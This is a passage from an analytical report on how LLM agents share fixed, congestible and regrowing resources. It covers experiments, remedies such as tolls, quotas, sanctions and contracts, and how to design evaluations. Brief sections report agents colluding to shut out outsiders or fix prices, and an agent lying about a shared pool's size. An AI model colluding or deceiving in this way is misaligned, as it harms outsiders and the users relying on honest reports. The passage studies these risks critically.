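| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups with similar dispositions |

When capacity was below 4, the coin-flipping agents overloaded the resource least often and the identical learners most often. Levels 4 and 5 did best at capacities of 4 or more, with almost no overload when capacity was high. The overload curves crossed near a capacity of half the population, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce but increased it when capacity was plentiful. With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10.

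The crossover may come mostly from how Johnson set the dispositions. In the main test they started evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. If all the models make the same forecast, the formula gives an average of 3.5 requests a round, regardless of capacity. That is too many for a capacity of 3 but fits within a capacity of 4. The coin flips use no language model, but they average exactly C requests because their probability is calculated from the capacity and the number of agents.

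### The arithmetic of correlated groups

Agents that act together make demand swing more widely. If each agent makes a request half the time, and the members of a group always make the same choice, the variance of total demand is a quarter of the sum of the squared group sizes. Seven independent agents have a variance of 7/4. Two groups of three and a single agent have

(3² + 3² + 1²) / 4 = 19/4

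and seven agents that all act together have 49/4. Johnson argues that forming groups reduces overload under scarcity because it prevents one herd of seven.

But wider swings in demand don't always cause more frequent overload. With a capacity of 2, seven independent agents that each make a request half the time exceed capacity in 77 percent of rounds. Seven that all act together exceed it in only 50 percent, though by much more when they do. Overload also depends on average demand and on how the groups' requests are related. For example, if one group of three makes requests exactly when the other holds back, total demand is always 3 or 4, so it always exceeds a capacity of 2 but never a capacity of 4.

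Overload counts also leave out idle capacity. At a capacity of 5, agents that flip coins overload the resource in 36 percent of rounds. Level 5 agents rarely overload it, but they make only around 3 to 4 requests a round on average. If the resource turns away only the excess, it serves about 4.5 coin-flipping agents a round, so they use it better. If an overload stops everyone from being served, it serves only about 2.7, and the more elaborate agents do better. The best level therefore depends on the rationing rule.

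The scores can mislead in a similar way. At a capacity of 1, agents that followed their forecasts won 84 percent of rounds at level 5, although the resource was overloaded in about 92 percent of rounds. An agent that holds back during an overload wins the round, so in about 90 percent or more of those wins the agent got no access to the resource.

Johnson's title is broader than this evidence supports. The levels add variety, an adjustable number and a rule for forming groups, but none gives the agents a better understanding of the resource. The experiment is better evidence that adaptive agents can do worse than random agents that have the right request rate.

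### Larger models in the same kind of game

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), a companion study, used commercial models that knew the capacity and chose for themselves. Groups of four agents competed for two places. Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by independent coin flips would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

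Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models reason more alike and so act together more often. If any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of demand grows by a factor of

1 + (N − 1)ρ

where N is the number of agents. Correlation alone can't explain the result for the larger models, however. An overload takes at least three requests, so a group that overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds must average at least 2.2 requests for two places. These agents asked too often, whether or not they also asked together.

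Self-interest could explain part of this. The agents aimed to maximise their own payoffs, and the scoring was the same as in Johnson's game. Four selfish agents that randomise in the same way are in equilibrium when each makes a request about 65 percent of the time, which causes overload in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models came close to that figure, but the larger ones did worse than both selfish randomising and the coin flips.

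The comparison between large and small models is weak, because the 43 runs also varied in personality prompts, capacity and how much randomness the researchers added. The prompts may have mattered more than model size. In groups of three large-model agents competing for one place, overload ranged from 25 percent when all had a cautious prompt to 89 percent when all had an optimistic one.

The reported behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the headline overload rate of 72.5 percent. Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 large-model agents from groups of four in a cluster whose members contributed to an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. If a group of four overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds, its members must contribute to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average.

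### Which resource features change the effect

Capability is most likely to help when a small group depends on a regrowing stock for a long time, because careful self-interest then favours restraint. This is consistent with newer models keeping GovSim's lake full and with Claude Haiku's results in the fishery. Capability doesn't guarantee restraint, since agents may still expect others to take too much. It also does little to prevent overuse in large groups, where each agent gains from taking more but bears almost none of the damage.

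Better reasoning may not help agents spread out across servers when the places on each server are indivisible. In the two-server study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 crowded onto one server much as cheaper models did, though such crowding matters only when places are scarce.

For fixed stocks, the effect of capability probably depends on what unused units are worth and whose interests the agent serves. In the overnight token-budget test, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved more than twice the value of Sonnet 5 teams when they could talk. But the agents weren't told to maximise their own payoff at others' expense, so the result doesn't show how more capable selfish agents would use a stock that is running out.

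The cleanest evidence comes from changing how much a single model reasons, and the results are mixed. Extended thinking slightly reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions, while reasoning shortened GPT-5.4 mini's journeys under the shared warning. These experiments used different models, goals and group sizes, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the resource. None of the studies tested the same agents on all three kinds of resource with the same goal and group size.

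There is even less evidence on learning from reward. It comes mainly from simple trial-and-error learners and from Johnson's agents, whose language models never changed. The commercial models in these experiments could respond to earlier rounds in their prompts, but the researchers didn't train them on the results. The experiments therefore didn't test whether such training would teach current models to preserve a shared resource or to exploit it more effectively.

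## Which remedies suit which kind of resource?

More capable agents don't reliably share better, so whoever runs a shared resource may have to change the rules instead. The right rule depends on how agents waste the resource. They waste a fixed stock by racing for it or using it for the wrong jobs, and they waste crowded capacity by all requesting it at once. They can also destroy a degradable resource's future supply, so a rule that divides today's supply fairly may still leave them with nothing later.

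### Dividing or selling a fixed stock

The simplest way to stop a race is to give each agent its own share. In the earlier model, four agents raced through 1,000 computing hours because each expected the others to take part of whatever it saved. If each agent has a private account of 250 hours, the others can't touch its savings, so it does best by spending 10 percent of its account, or 25 hours, which is what the planner would give it. This works only if agents can keep unused hours. If the hours expire at the end of each round, every agent has a reason to spend them on anything.

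Dividing a resource into equal accounts can still leave some of it with less important jobs. In the overnight token budget test, an equal split would give 25 million tokens to each researcher, including the one who was happy to drop routine checks. An operator who knows which work matters most can rank the jobs, as some of the lead agents in that test did. If only the users know, the operator has to find out, and simply asking them gives them a reason to exaggerate.

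In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest an auction in which every user starts with the same amount of a virtual currency. Agents bid on their users' behalf for things like computing power and high-priority task slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" for such an auction requires that no user prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own.

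Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and a provider sells 10 hours for tonight and 10 for next week, all at 10 credits an hour. The first user values an hour tonight at 3 points and an hour next week at 1, while the second values either at 1. If the first buys all of tonight's hours and the second buys all of next week's, they get 30 and 10 points respectively, and neither would prefer the other's hours. Splitting each period's hours equally would have given them 20 and 10.

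Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair result. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable agents may bid more effectively, and that the auction excludes people who have no agent or don't want to send one.

Payments can also help when a resource is indivisible. An agent that gives way could receive credits to spend on a later request, so it would still get something. The three Claude agents that had to rewrite one program in different languages could not compensate each other this way.

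### Tolls and assigned slots for crowded capacity

In Pigou's example, everyone crowds onto the fast server, although a planner would send only half the agents there. A toll can correct this by charging each user for the delay it causes others, which is half an hour in total at the planner's split. When a fraction x of the agents use the fast server, each waits x hours. With a toll τ worth half an hour, agents therefore join until the wait plus the toll equals the slow server's one hour:

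x + τ = 1

which happens when exactly half of them are there. The average wait falls from 60 minutes to 45.

The fee alone leaves no agent better off. Agents on the fast server wait 30 minutes and pay the equivalent of another 30, while the rest wait an hour. The whole gain is in the revenue, which averages the equivalent of 15 minutes per agent. If the operator shares it equally among all the agents, each bears the equivalent of a 45-minute wait. The rebate doesn't draw agents back to the fast server, because they get the same amount whichever server they use.

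The toll doesn't have to be exact. If it is set at half the right level, three quarters of the agents use the fast server and the average wait is just under 49 minutes, so the toll still achieves three quarters of the possible saving. A toll that is 50 percent too high saves the same amount of time.

A price can also replace a wasteful queue. On the earlier four-slot server, selfish agents joined the queue until each lost 0.7 of a job's value to waiting, which benefited nobody. If the operator auctions the four places each hour, agents will bid up to the same 0.7, but the operator receives the money, so the total value is 5.8 an hour instead of 3.0. A lottery that rejects the losers early does just as well when all jobs are worth the same, but the auction is better when some are worth more than others.

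Tolls work only if agents take the cost into account. In Anthropic's flooded queue, agents sent more than 20,000 requests for each job the system accepted. If each request had cost a thousandth of a job's value, they would have paid over 20 times what the accepted jobs were worth. An agent that weighed this cost would have stopped polling, but one whose instructions never mentioned the toll might not have, so a hard limit on requests is a useful backup.

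Software agents can also follow a timetable. With ten agents and four slots, agents 1 to 4 can go first, then 5 to 8, then 9, 10, 1 and 2, and so on. Each agent gets two turns in every five rounds, and the server is never overloaded. But a slot stays empty if its owner has no job, so a timetable works best when demand is steady. Agents that can't agree on a timetable can randomise, as some models did when they received private numbers in the two-server tests.

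### Quotas that follow the stock

Prices and timetables don't protect a stock that regrows unless something also limits total use. Without a limit, for example, bidders at an auction could buy every fish.

A limit can fail too if it never changes. Take the earlier lake that holds up to 100 units, starts at 50 and has a growth rate r of 0.4. Its maximum sustainable yield is 10, so a manager sets a quota of 10 units a round. Then the water warms and r falls to 0.3. The lake can now replace at most

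0.3 × 100 / 4 = 7.5

units a round. The stock drops by 2.5 units in the first round, then by more each time as regrowth shrinks. Every agent obeys the quota, and the lake is empty in round 13.

The table compares the fixed quota with two rules that depend on the stock. A share quota lets the group take a fifth of the stock counted at the start of the round. A floor rule lets the group take only what exceeds 50 units after regrowth. At the old growth rate, all three rules would have allowed 10 units a round.

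| Rule | Stock after 10 rounds | Stock after 30 rounds | Total taken in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 18 | 0 | 128 |
| Share quota | 38 | 34 | 226 |
| Floor rule | 50 | 50 | 225 |

A manager can use the share quota or the floor rule without knowing that regrowth has changed, but must count the stock. Moderate counting errors do little harm. If the count is 20 percent too high, the floor rule keeps about 42 units in the lake and still yields 7.3 a round. The floor rule's main drawback is that agents get nothing while the stock is below the floor, which is a problem if they need a minimum amount every round.

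Counting the stock doesn't show how much capacity has been lost to wear, so the manager has to measure capacity separately. Preventing wear is often easier than repairing it. For example, the energy reserve in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study needs more than 11 rounds to recover half of its lost capacity, even with light use.

Repairs that take effort create their own dilemma. Suppose an agent can spend an hour cleaning up shared code, which would save each of ten agents, itself included, 20 minutes. The group would save 200 minutes for 60 minutes of work, but the agent doing the work would lose 40 minutes overall. The operator can assign the job to someone or require agents to clean up whatever they change.

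### Monitoring and sanctions

A sanction deters overuse if the chance of a penalty times its size is larger than the gain. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated ten simple programs that shared a regrowing stock. Each program picked another at random, inspected it with some probability, and might then punish it for exceeding the group's limit.

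If the chances of inspecting and punishing are both 50 percent, a violator has only about a 22 percent chance of being punished in a round. A penalty of 10 units then reduces a violator's payoff by about 2.2 units on average, so any violation that gains more than that is still worthwhile. Software that checks every withdrawal can use a much smaller penalty or refuse the withdrawal. In Gupta and colleagues' simulations, cooperation declined rapidly after they switched punishment off.

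Milder punishments sometimes work better than harsh ones. In the earlier models, agents could sustain cooperation by threatening to race forever if anyone took too much. But if bad luck looks like cheating in 5 percent of rounds, that threat ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average, even when nobody cheats. Ostrom and her colleagues found no community that used this threat. Successful groups tended to start with small penalties and increase them for repeat violations.

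### Ostrom's principles for software agents

Graduated sanctions are one of eight design principles that Ostrom published in 1990, after comparing communities that had sustained shared resources for a long time with others that had failed. In a 2009 review of more than 100 studies, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás found that about two thirds supported the principles. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how directly each principle applies to software agents.

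| Principle | What it requires | Can software apply it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and what it includes | Yes, with access keys |
| Fit with local conditions | Limits suit the resource, and costs are in proportion to benefits | Partly: software can apply a formula, but someone has to choose it |
| Collective choice | Most of those affected can help change the rules | Partly: agents can vote, but may not represent their users |
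| Monitoring | Users, or people accountable to them, check both use and the state of the resource | Yes for use, but quality is harder to check |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with repeated violations | Yes, with access limits |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Partly: some disputes need a human |
| Right to organise | Authorities let users make their own rules | No: the operator has to allow it |
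| Nested levels | Small groups manage parts of a larger system | Yes, with budgets inside budgets |

Researchers have adapted the principles for AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the boundary principle both to what a group pools, such as a compute allocation, and to who belongs to the group. According to *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), Pitt and co-authors formalised the principles for computational agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares the principles with 16 governance functions in a scheme based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The principles cover eight of these functions, but none of those concerned with maintaining shared values.

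Sanctions must be adapted to work on software agents. Steven Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know it was penalized. His protocol for shared knowledge bases therefore restricts an agent's access in steps, from a warning to a rate limit, suspension and finally a ban. It quarantines malfunctioning agents instead of punishing them. His simulation of 100 agents never triggered these sanctions, so their effect is unknown.

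Bans are weak if an agent can return under a new name. Steven Johnson's protocol gives newcomers little voting weight and no right to review others' work, which makes a new identity less useful. Voting is also weak when agents share a model, because their judgments are correlated. Five copies that vote the same way provide little more evidence than one.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

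An operator can also leave agents free to act selfishly but change which actions serve their interests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues had six model configurations play five games. Four were social dilemmas, and the fifth was the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is already an equilibrium but a risky one. The table shows average scores in the four dilemmas, again on a scale from 0 for selfish play to 1 for full cooperation.

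| Mechanism | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer histories | Partners change, and agents also see how past partners behaved with others | 0.227 |
| Reputation | Partners change, and agents see each partner's recent games | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing together | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them | 0.695 |
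| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

In the three-player public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by keeping its contribution, whatever the others do. If the players sign a contract that makes anyone who does this pay 0.3 to each of the others, a player would pay 0.6 to gain 0.5, so every player does better by contributing. The contract works like a toll paid to the other users. Tewolde and colleagues had each agent propose a contract or mediator and then held a vote, so one good proposal was often enough.

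A mediator can make its choices depend on which agents delegate to it. In Pigou's example, it could send half the agents to each server, but an agent that refused to delegate could take the fast server and wait only 30 minutes. The mediator could deter this by announcing that if any agent refuses, it will send all the others to the fast server, so that the refuser waits an hour too. This threat works in theory, but a single faulty agent could trigger it and make everyone wait an hour.

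A remedy can benefit some models more than others, which average scores don't show. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. The ranking of remedies also depends on which models take part. Once better-scoring models had become more common, mediation (1.000) and contracts (0.999) were barely ahead of repetition (0.992).

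Each of these games is a single choice with fixed payoffs and no stock, queue or regrowth, so the ranking may not carry over to shared resources. Contracts are simpler when each action always does the same damage, but on a lake the right payment for catching an extra fish depends on how many are left. On crowded servers, a contract that rewarded everyone for the same choice could make the crowding worse, while a mediator could send agents to different servers. Tewolde also cautions that *CoopEval* compares particular versions of each mechanism and that other versions could change the ranking.

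### Limits that agents vote for

Gupta and colleagues tested LLM agents on a regrowing stock. The agents received no payoff formula. They chose how hard to harvest, could punish one another at a cost, saw how others were doing, and voted each round on a rule in plain language. A run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

The researchers then removed voting, learning from others' results, or both, in groups of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B agents. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with only learning from others and 27.1 with only voting. The average for all four versions was 21.0, so groups with both must have lasted about 23. Agents that watched others may have copied whoever had just harvested the most, which would explain why voting worked better alone. With only voting, GPT-4o groups lasted just 16.7 rounds, compared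 with an average of 32.3 for the other two models. The LLM tests didn't remove punishment separately, so they don't show how much it helped.

A voted limit can also be too strict. In the version with fast regrowth, the growth rate was 0.6, compared with 0.2 in the harsh version, so the maximum sustainable yield was three times as large. The agents used up a fixed amount each round, and smaller models that started with altruistic instructions sometimes harvested too little in the fast-regrowth version and starved.

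How a group combines votes matters if some members are greedy. With the simple programs, Gupta and colleagues set the limit at the median proposal. If five agents propose limits of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 30, the median is 3 but the average is 8, so the median gives the greedy agent much less influence.

### Unequal power and friendly agents

Limits also have to apply to the most powerful user. Across 11 models in Borah's game with a shared pool of $120, the share of groups that preserved the pool was 34.5 percent lower when one agent moved last than when all had equal power. It was 72.7 percent lower when that agent could also take everything left, and 87.3 percent lower when it could also lie about the size of the pool.

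In a separate test, o4-mini recognised every false announcement, yet none of its groups preserved the pool when the powerful agent could lie. The agents had no way to punish or exclude anyone, and the $30 withdrawal limit allowed four of them to empty the $120 pool in one round. Software could have prevented the collapse by refusing any withdrawal above $15. Four agents could then have taken at most $60, and the remaining $60 would have doubled back to $120.

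Operators can also try to make agents friendlier, which is easier than changing the rules. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in GovSim's fishery, through their prompts, how much they liked one another, trusted one another's statements or followed one another's suggestions. In groups of three, positive relationships produced clearly better results than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

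Describing relationships as positive didn't always raise scores compared with not describing them. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, Llama-3.3-70B often scored higher, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes scored lower. Calling the relationships neutral lowered scores in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three. An operator therefore has to test such a prompt on the model they plan to use and compare the results with those from a prompt that doesn't describe relationships.

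Shen and colleagues also found that friendlier agents can agree on the wrong answer. They had three open-weight models debate exam questions, with prompts describing how the models responded to one another's opinions. When the models disagreed at first, they ended up unanimously wrong 11 percent of the time with negative relationships and 32 percent with positive ones. Readiness to agree can help at a lake where everyone needs to follow the same limit. It could do harm on crowded servers, where agents need to make different choices, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

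### When cooperation harms outsiders

Agents can share a resource well among themselves while making outsiders worse off. Suppose four agents reserve all four slots on a server for routine jobs worth 0.5 each and turn away two outsiders whose jobs are worth 1 each. The four agents' jobs have a total value of 2, but serving both outsiders and two of the agents would have produced 3. An evaluation that scored only the four agents would show perfect cooperation.

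Some of the remedies above make this easier. Clear boundaries keep people out, and a contract that discourages overuse could also enforce a price-fixing agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that agents can learn to favour members of their own group. Two of the three agents sharing a graphics processor queue in Huang and colleagues' study behaved in much the same way.

Outsiders may lose even more if the users don't cooperate, since a collapsed fishery has nothing left for customers or future fishers. This defence of cooperation is weaker for a congestible resource such as a server, which recovers by the next round whether or not its users cooperate. Their agreement therefore helps outsiders only if it leaves some capacity free for them.

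Including outsiders in the planner benchmark makes some of the harm visible. In the server example, the benchmark is 3 and the members' arrangement achieves only 2. In a fishery, the size of the stock is also a clue. If fishers on the lake with r at 0.4 take only 5 units a round, the stock climbs to about 85, far above the level where regrowth peaks. Unless fishing is expensive, they are probably limiting their catch to keep prices high rather than to conserve fish. Tewolde argues that evaluations should examine who benefits from cooperation and who is made worse off, and proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, including any safety failures. Researchers are still studying whether these mechanisms also make collusion easier.

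Operators can also protect outsiders directly, for example by charging users for pollution or reserving capacity for newcomers. If an operator reserves one of a server's four slots for outsiders who appear in only half the rounds, an eighth of the server's capacity goes unused. Letting members use the slot until an outsider asks for it avoids most of that waste, if the members can pause or move their jobs quickly.

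## How can an evaluation vary the resource and measure cooperation?

Most experiments on sharing among AI agents use only one kind of resource, and they differ from one another in goals, payoffs and group sizes. To measure how the kind of resource affects cooperation, an evaluation has to change the resource and keep everything else the same. Swapping one update rule for another isn't enough, because a new rule usually also changes how much there is to share and how much an agent gains by taking more.

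### What an evaluation must specify

A complete description of an evaluation covers the resource's state and update rule, the rationing rule, the available actions, the agents' objectives, what the agents see, whether they can communicate, how long the run lasts and who is in the group. Changing any of these can change the result. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), LLM agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. The agents saw only market totals and didn't know how many others were bidding. They moved away from equilibrium play when the prompt described several rounds and a non-zero-sum game. If two tests state the objective or the horizon differently, a difference in sharing may therefore have nothing to do with the resource.

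The test below is the author's own design, meant as an illustration, and nobody has run it. Eight agents run computing jobs for 24 rounds. Each round, every agent receives an important job worth 5 points and a routine job worth 2. Each job needs five machine-hours, and a job that doesn't run in its own round lapses. Only the source of the machine-hours differs between the three versions:

- The budget is finite. It holds 960 hours for the whole run and never refills.
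- The server is congestible. It provides 40 hours every round, and unused hours don't carry over.
- The pool is degradable. It can hold K = 400 hours and starts with S = 200. At the start of each round it grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/400), which peaks at 40 hours when S is 200. If fewer than 10 hours remain after a round, the pool is lost for good.

All three can supply 40 hours a round for 24 rounds, which is exactly enough to run every important job. The other settings are the same in each version:

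| Part of the test | Setting |
|---|---|
| Rationing rule | If the submitted jobs need more hours than are available, a lottery decides which ones run |
| Actions | Submit both jobs, either one or neither |
| Objective | Earn as many points as possible for oneself |
| What agents see | The full rules, the hours available, the group's use last round and their own results |
| Communication | None |
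| Horizon | 24 rounds, which the agents know |
| Group | Eight copies of one model |

The incentives also match. A planner would run every important job and no routine ones, for 40 points a round and 960 in total. A selfish agent would submit both of its jobs. On the server, this earns it more points than submitting only the important one, whatever the others do. Even if the other seven submit only their important jobs, each of the agent's two jobs has an 8 in 9 chance of running, so it averages 6.2 points instead of 5.

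In the budget version, an agent that withholds a routine job loses 2 points and saves five hours. If the others keep submitting everything, the agent's share of those hours is worth about 0.4 points later. In the pool version, the saved hours also grow, but the agent's share is still worth less than 1 point. Everyone submitting everything is therefore an equilibrium in all three versions, and cooperating always means withholding the routine job. If agents withhold it more often in one version, the kind of resource is the likely reason.

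The jobs have to be indivisible for this to work. If the server gave each agent five hours, every agent would run its important job, and asking for too much would do no harm.

### What the pool is worth at the end

A test that ends after a fixed number of rounds rewards a group for using up whatever is left in the last round. Willis and colleagues designed a common-pool game in which agents harvest a resource that regrows, such as a forest. Each agent gets 40 units if everyone shows restraint for all 20 rounds, but the group's highest score, 42 units each, requires everyone to show restraint for 19 rounds and then extract the whole stock in the last.

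The pool has the same flaw. A planner could run every important job, add 33 routine jobs during the last five rounds and earn 1,026 points, leaving about seven hours in the pool. Hiding the end date from the agents, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did, prevents them from planning to take more at the end, but it doesn't fix the planner benchmark if the planner knows when the run ends.

A better solution is to score the final stock. The group could receive 0.5 points for every hour above 200 at the end and lose 0.5 for every hour below, with the total split equally among the agents. A routine job earns 0.4 points an hour and an important one earns 1, so the planner still runs all the important jobs but gains nothing by adding routine ones. The planner's total is then 960, as in the other versions. The dilemma remains, because a routine job earns its owner 2 points, while the owner's share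 of the penalty for five missing hours is only about 0.3.

Once this version works, the designer can add wear. Suppose each round that ends with fewer than 100 hours in the pool permanently lowers K by 20. If a group submits every job for three rounds and then rests for two, the pool recovers to 123 hours, but K has fallen to 360. The pool can now regrow at most 36 hours per round instead of 40, so it can no longer sustain all eight important jobs. If the group later brings the pool back to 200 hours, it receives no penalty for the final stock, although the pool can support less work than before. An evaluation with wear therefore has to penalize lost capacity as well, or report it separately.

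### Varying demand

The evaluation should run each version with demand below, at and above supply. In the low-demand condition, six of the eight agents receive an important job each round, in rotation, and nobody receives a routine job, so total demand is 30 hours. In the middle condition, every agent receives one important job, for 40 hours. The high-demand condition adds the routine jobs and brings demand to 80. (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed supply instead, by varying how fast their reserve regrew.)

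The low-demand condition is an abundance control because every job can run and no agent has a reason to hold back. If agents still withhold jobs, they are cautious by habit or have misread the instructions, and withholding jobs under high demand is then weak evidence of cooperation. The control also helps explain overuse. If the agents in the energy study had drained the reserve even when it could replace all the energy they needed, the prompt or the set of actions would have been a likely cause.

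Steps between 40 and 80 hours would show whether behaviour changes gradually or suddenly as hours become scarce.

### Separating misunderstanding from selfishness

An agent that empties the pool may be selfish, or it may have misjudged how the pool regrows. A control in which one agent runs all eight agents' jobs helps tell these apart. If that agent scores close to 960 points while groups of agents using the same model don't, the problem is in sharing the pool.

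The single agent used for comparison must see only what the group's members see. In *MASBench* (2026), agents carry resources to warehouses with limited room and see only part of the map, while the reference planner sees all of it. If the agents do worse than this planner, the cause may be poor cooperation or missing information. One solution is to compute two benchmarks, one with full information and one limited to what the agents collectively know.

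A comprehension test shows in more detail what an agent has misunderstood. Piatti and colleagues used four tests of 150 problems each. The first covered the basic rules of the simulation, and the second required the model to choose a sustainable harvest without group discussion. In the third, the model had to find the group's sustainable limit under the assumption that everyone harvests equally. In the fourth, it had to form its own belief about what the others would do. A model that passes the third test but fails the fourth understands how the resource regrows but not how the group will behave.

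For the pool, one question might be how many hours remain if it starts a round with 160, regrows, and then loses 80 to jobs. The answer is about 118. Separate copies of the model should take the test, because the agents might learn from the questions what to watch for.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent uses its knowledge during a run. An extra condition could therefore show agents a forecast of the pool for each number of jobs the group might submit, without recommending a number. If agents withhold more jobs when they see the forecast, misunderstanding explains at least part of their overuse without it.

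Asking agents to choose jobs instead of amounts removes another source of error. In the games from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, a model that simply favours high numbers would look selfish when choosing how much to take from a pool and cooperative when choosing how much effort to make.

### Baselines

A total of 768 points is hard to interpret without knowing what other groups could have achieved. Two baselines are useful besides the planner benchmark and the equilibrium. In the greedy baseline, every agent takes as much as it can, or goes wherever there is most room, without considering the others. The best independent choice is the highest average that identical agents can reach if they can't communicate and all follow the same rule, which may be random.

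In the illustrative test, greedy play is also the equilibrium. All four baselines differ in the last round of the two-server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. In that round, nine agents had one job each, and one server had room for six jobs and the other for two.

| Baseline | How agents choose | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | At least six go to the larger server and at least two to the smaller | 8 |
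| Best independent choice | Each picks the larger server with probability 0.74 | 7.40 |
| Equilibrium in which all randomise alike | Each picks the larger server with probability 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Greedy | All nine pick the larger server | 6 |

An evaluation that doesn't account for the best independent choice would penalize identical agents for failing to do something they had no way to do. The same issue arises in the illustrative test if the server's 40 hours are split between two machines, one with 30 hours and the other with 10. The machines have room for eight jobs, but eight agents that submit only their important jobs and choose between the machines at random can complete at most 7.1 jobs a round on average.

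### A score from equilibrium to planner

A common way to compare results is to set the equilibrium at 0 and the planner at 1:

score = (group's total − equilibrium total) / (planner's total − equilibrium total)

Tewolde and colleagues used a similar scale, with full cooperation in place of the planner. The table shows the results of the illustrative test when demand is 80 hours, with scores in brackets. In the third column, four agents always withhold their routine jobs and the other four submit everything. In the last column, the group submits six important jobs each round and nothing else.

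| Version | Everyone submits everything | Half withhold routine jobs | Six important jobs a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 672 (0) | 768 (0.33) | 720 (0.17) |
| Server | 672 (0) | 768 (0.33) | 720 (0.17) |
| Pool | 138 (0) | 248 (0.13) | 770 (0.77) |

The budget and the server give the same totals because an hour of use completes the same amount of work in both. When all agents submit all their jobs, the budget lasts for 12 rounds in which every job runs, while the server runs half of the jobs in each of the 24 rounds. The pool collapses in the fifth round, so its equilibrium total is far lower.

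This difference makes scores hard to compare across versions. A group that submits six important jobs a round scores 0.17 with the budget or server and 0.77 with the pool, although it behaves the same way in all three. Most of the increase comes from the pool's lower zero point, and the rest from a reward for the extra hours left in the pool. An evaluation should therefore also report each total as a share of the planner's total. For this group, that share is 75 percent with the budget or server and 80 percent with the pool. The share of routine jobs that agents withhold is a better measure of behaviour than either the score or the share of the planner's total.

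The score is undefined when the equilibrium and planner totals are equal, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens in the illustrative test whenever demand is 40 hours or less. It would also happen in the energy study with a discount factor of 0.95, but not with one of 0.90 when supply is scarce. A researcher could therefore change whether the score is defined by changing the assumed discount factor, which the agents never see.

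The score is also too sensitive to small differences when the equilibrium total is close to the planner's. If the equilibrium total were 950 and the planner's 960, a difference of one important job would change the score by 0.5.

Many games have more than one equilibrium, so the score's zero point depends on which one the researcher picks. Suppose the server crashes when agents submit more than eight jobs, and no job runs that round. Everyone submitting only the important job is an equilibrium with the planner's total, because a ninth job would crash the server. Everyone submitting both jobs is also an equilibrium, with a total of zero, because no agent can prevent the crash alone. The agents' main problem here is which equilibrium they reach, so the share of runs that reach each one is more informative than a score.

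The two-server experiment has a second kind of equilibrium, in which seven agents choose the larger server, two choose the smaller, and together they complete all eight jobs. If the evaluation instead sets the zero score at the equilibrium where every agent randomises, identical agents making the best independent choice score only 0.15, and groups that all choose the larger server score −1.8.

Setting zero at the worst possible total avoids having to choose an equilibrium, but it can give selfish groups misleadingly high scores. In Willis and colleagues' threshold game with 16 agents, the total is 16 a round if nobody contributes and 40 if exactly eight do, which just meets the threshold. The worst total is 9, when only seven contribute. On a scale from 0 for the worst total to 1 for the best, a group in which nobody contributes scores 0.23.

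Scores above 1 may simply mean that the planner benchmark is too weak. In the energy study, for example, a group could in principle beat the planner by adjusting its use to the state of the reserve, which the planner couldn't do.

### Measures for a fixed stock

For the budget, the main measure is the value the group obtained from its hours. The number of hours used is a poor measure, because both a greedy group and a planner use all 960. Recording which jobs the group ran and when it used up its hours also helps, because a greedy group spends half its hours on routine jobs and has none left for the important jobs of the last 12 rounds.

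Fairness needs its own measure. Piatti and colleagues calculated equality from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If R is an agent's total and N is the number of agents,

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × sum of all R)

The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same total. When half the group withholds its routine jobs, the budget lasts 16 rounds. The agents that withhold jobs earn 80 points each, and the others earn 112. The equality score is still 0.92, although the others earned 40 percent more by taking advantage of this restraint. An evaluation should therefore also report how much the lowest-earning agent received, and whether the agents that withheld jobs earned less than the others.

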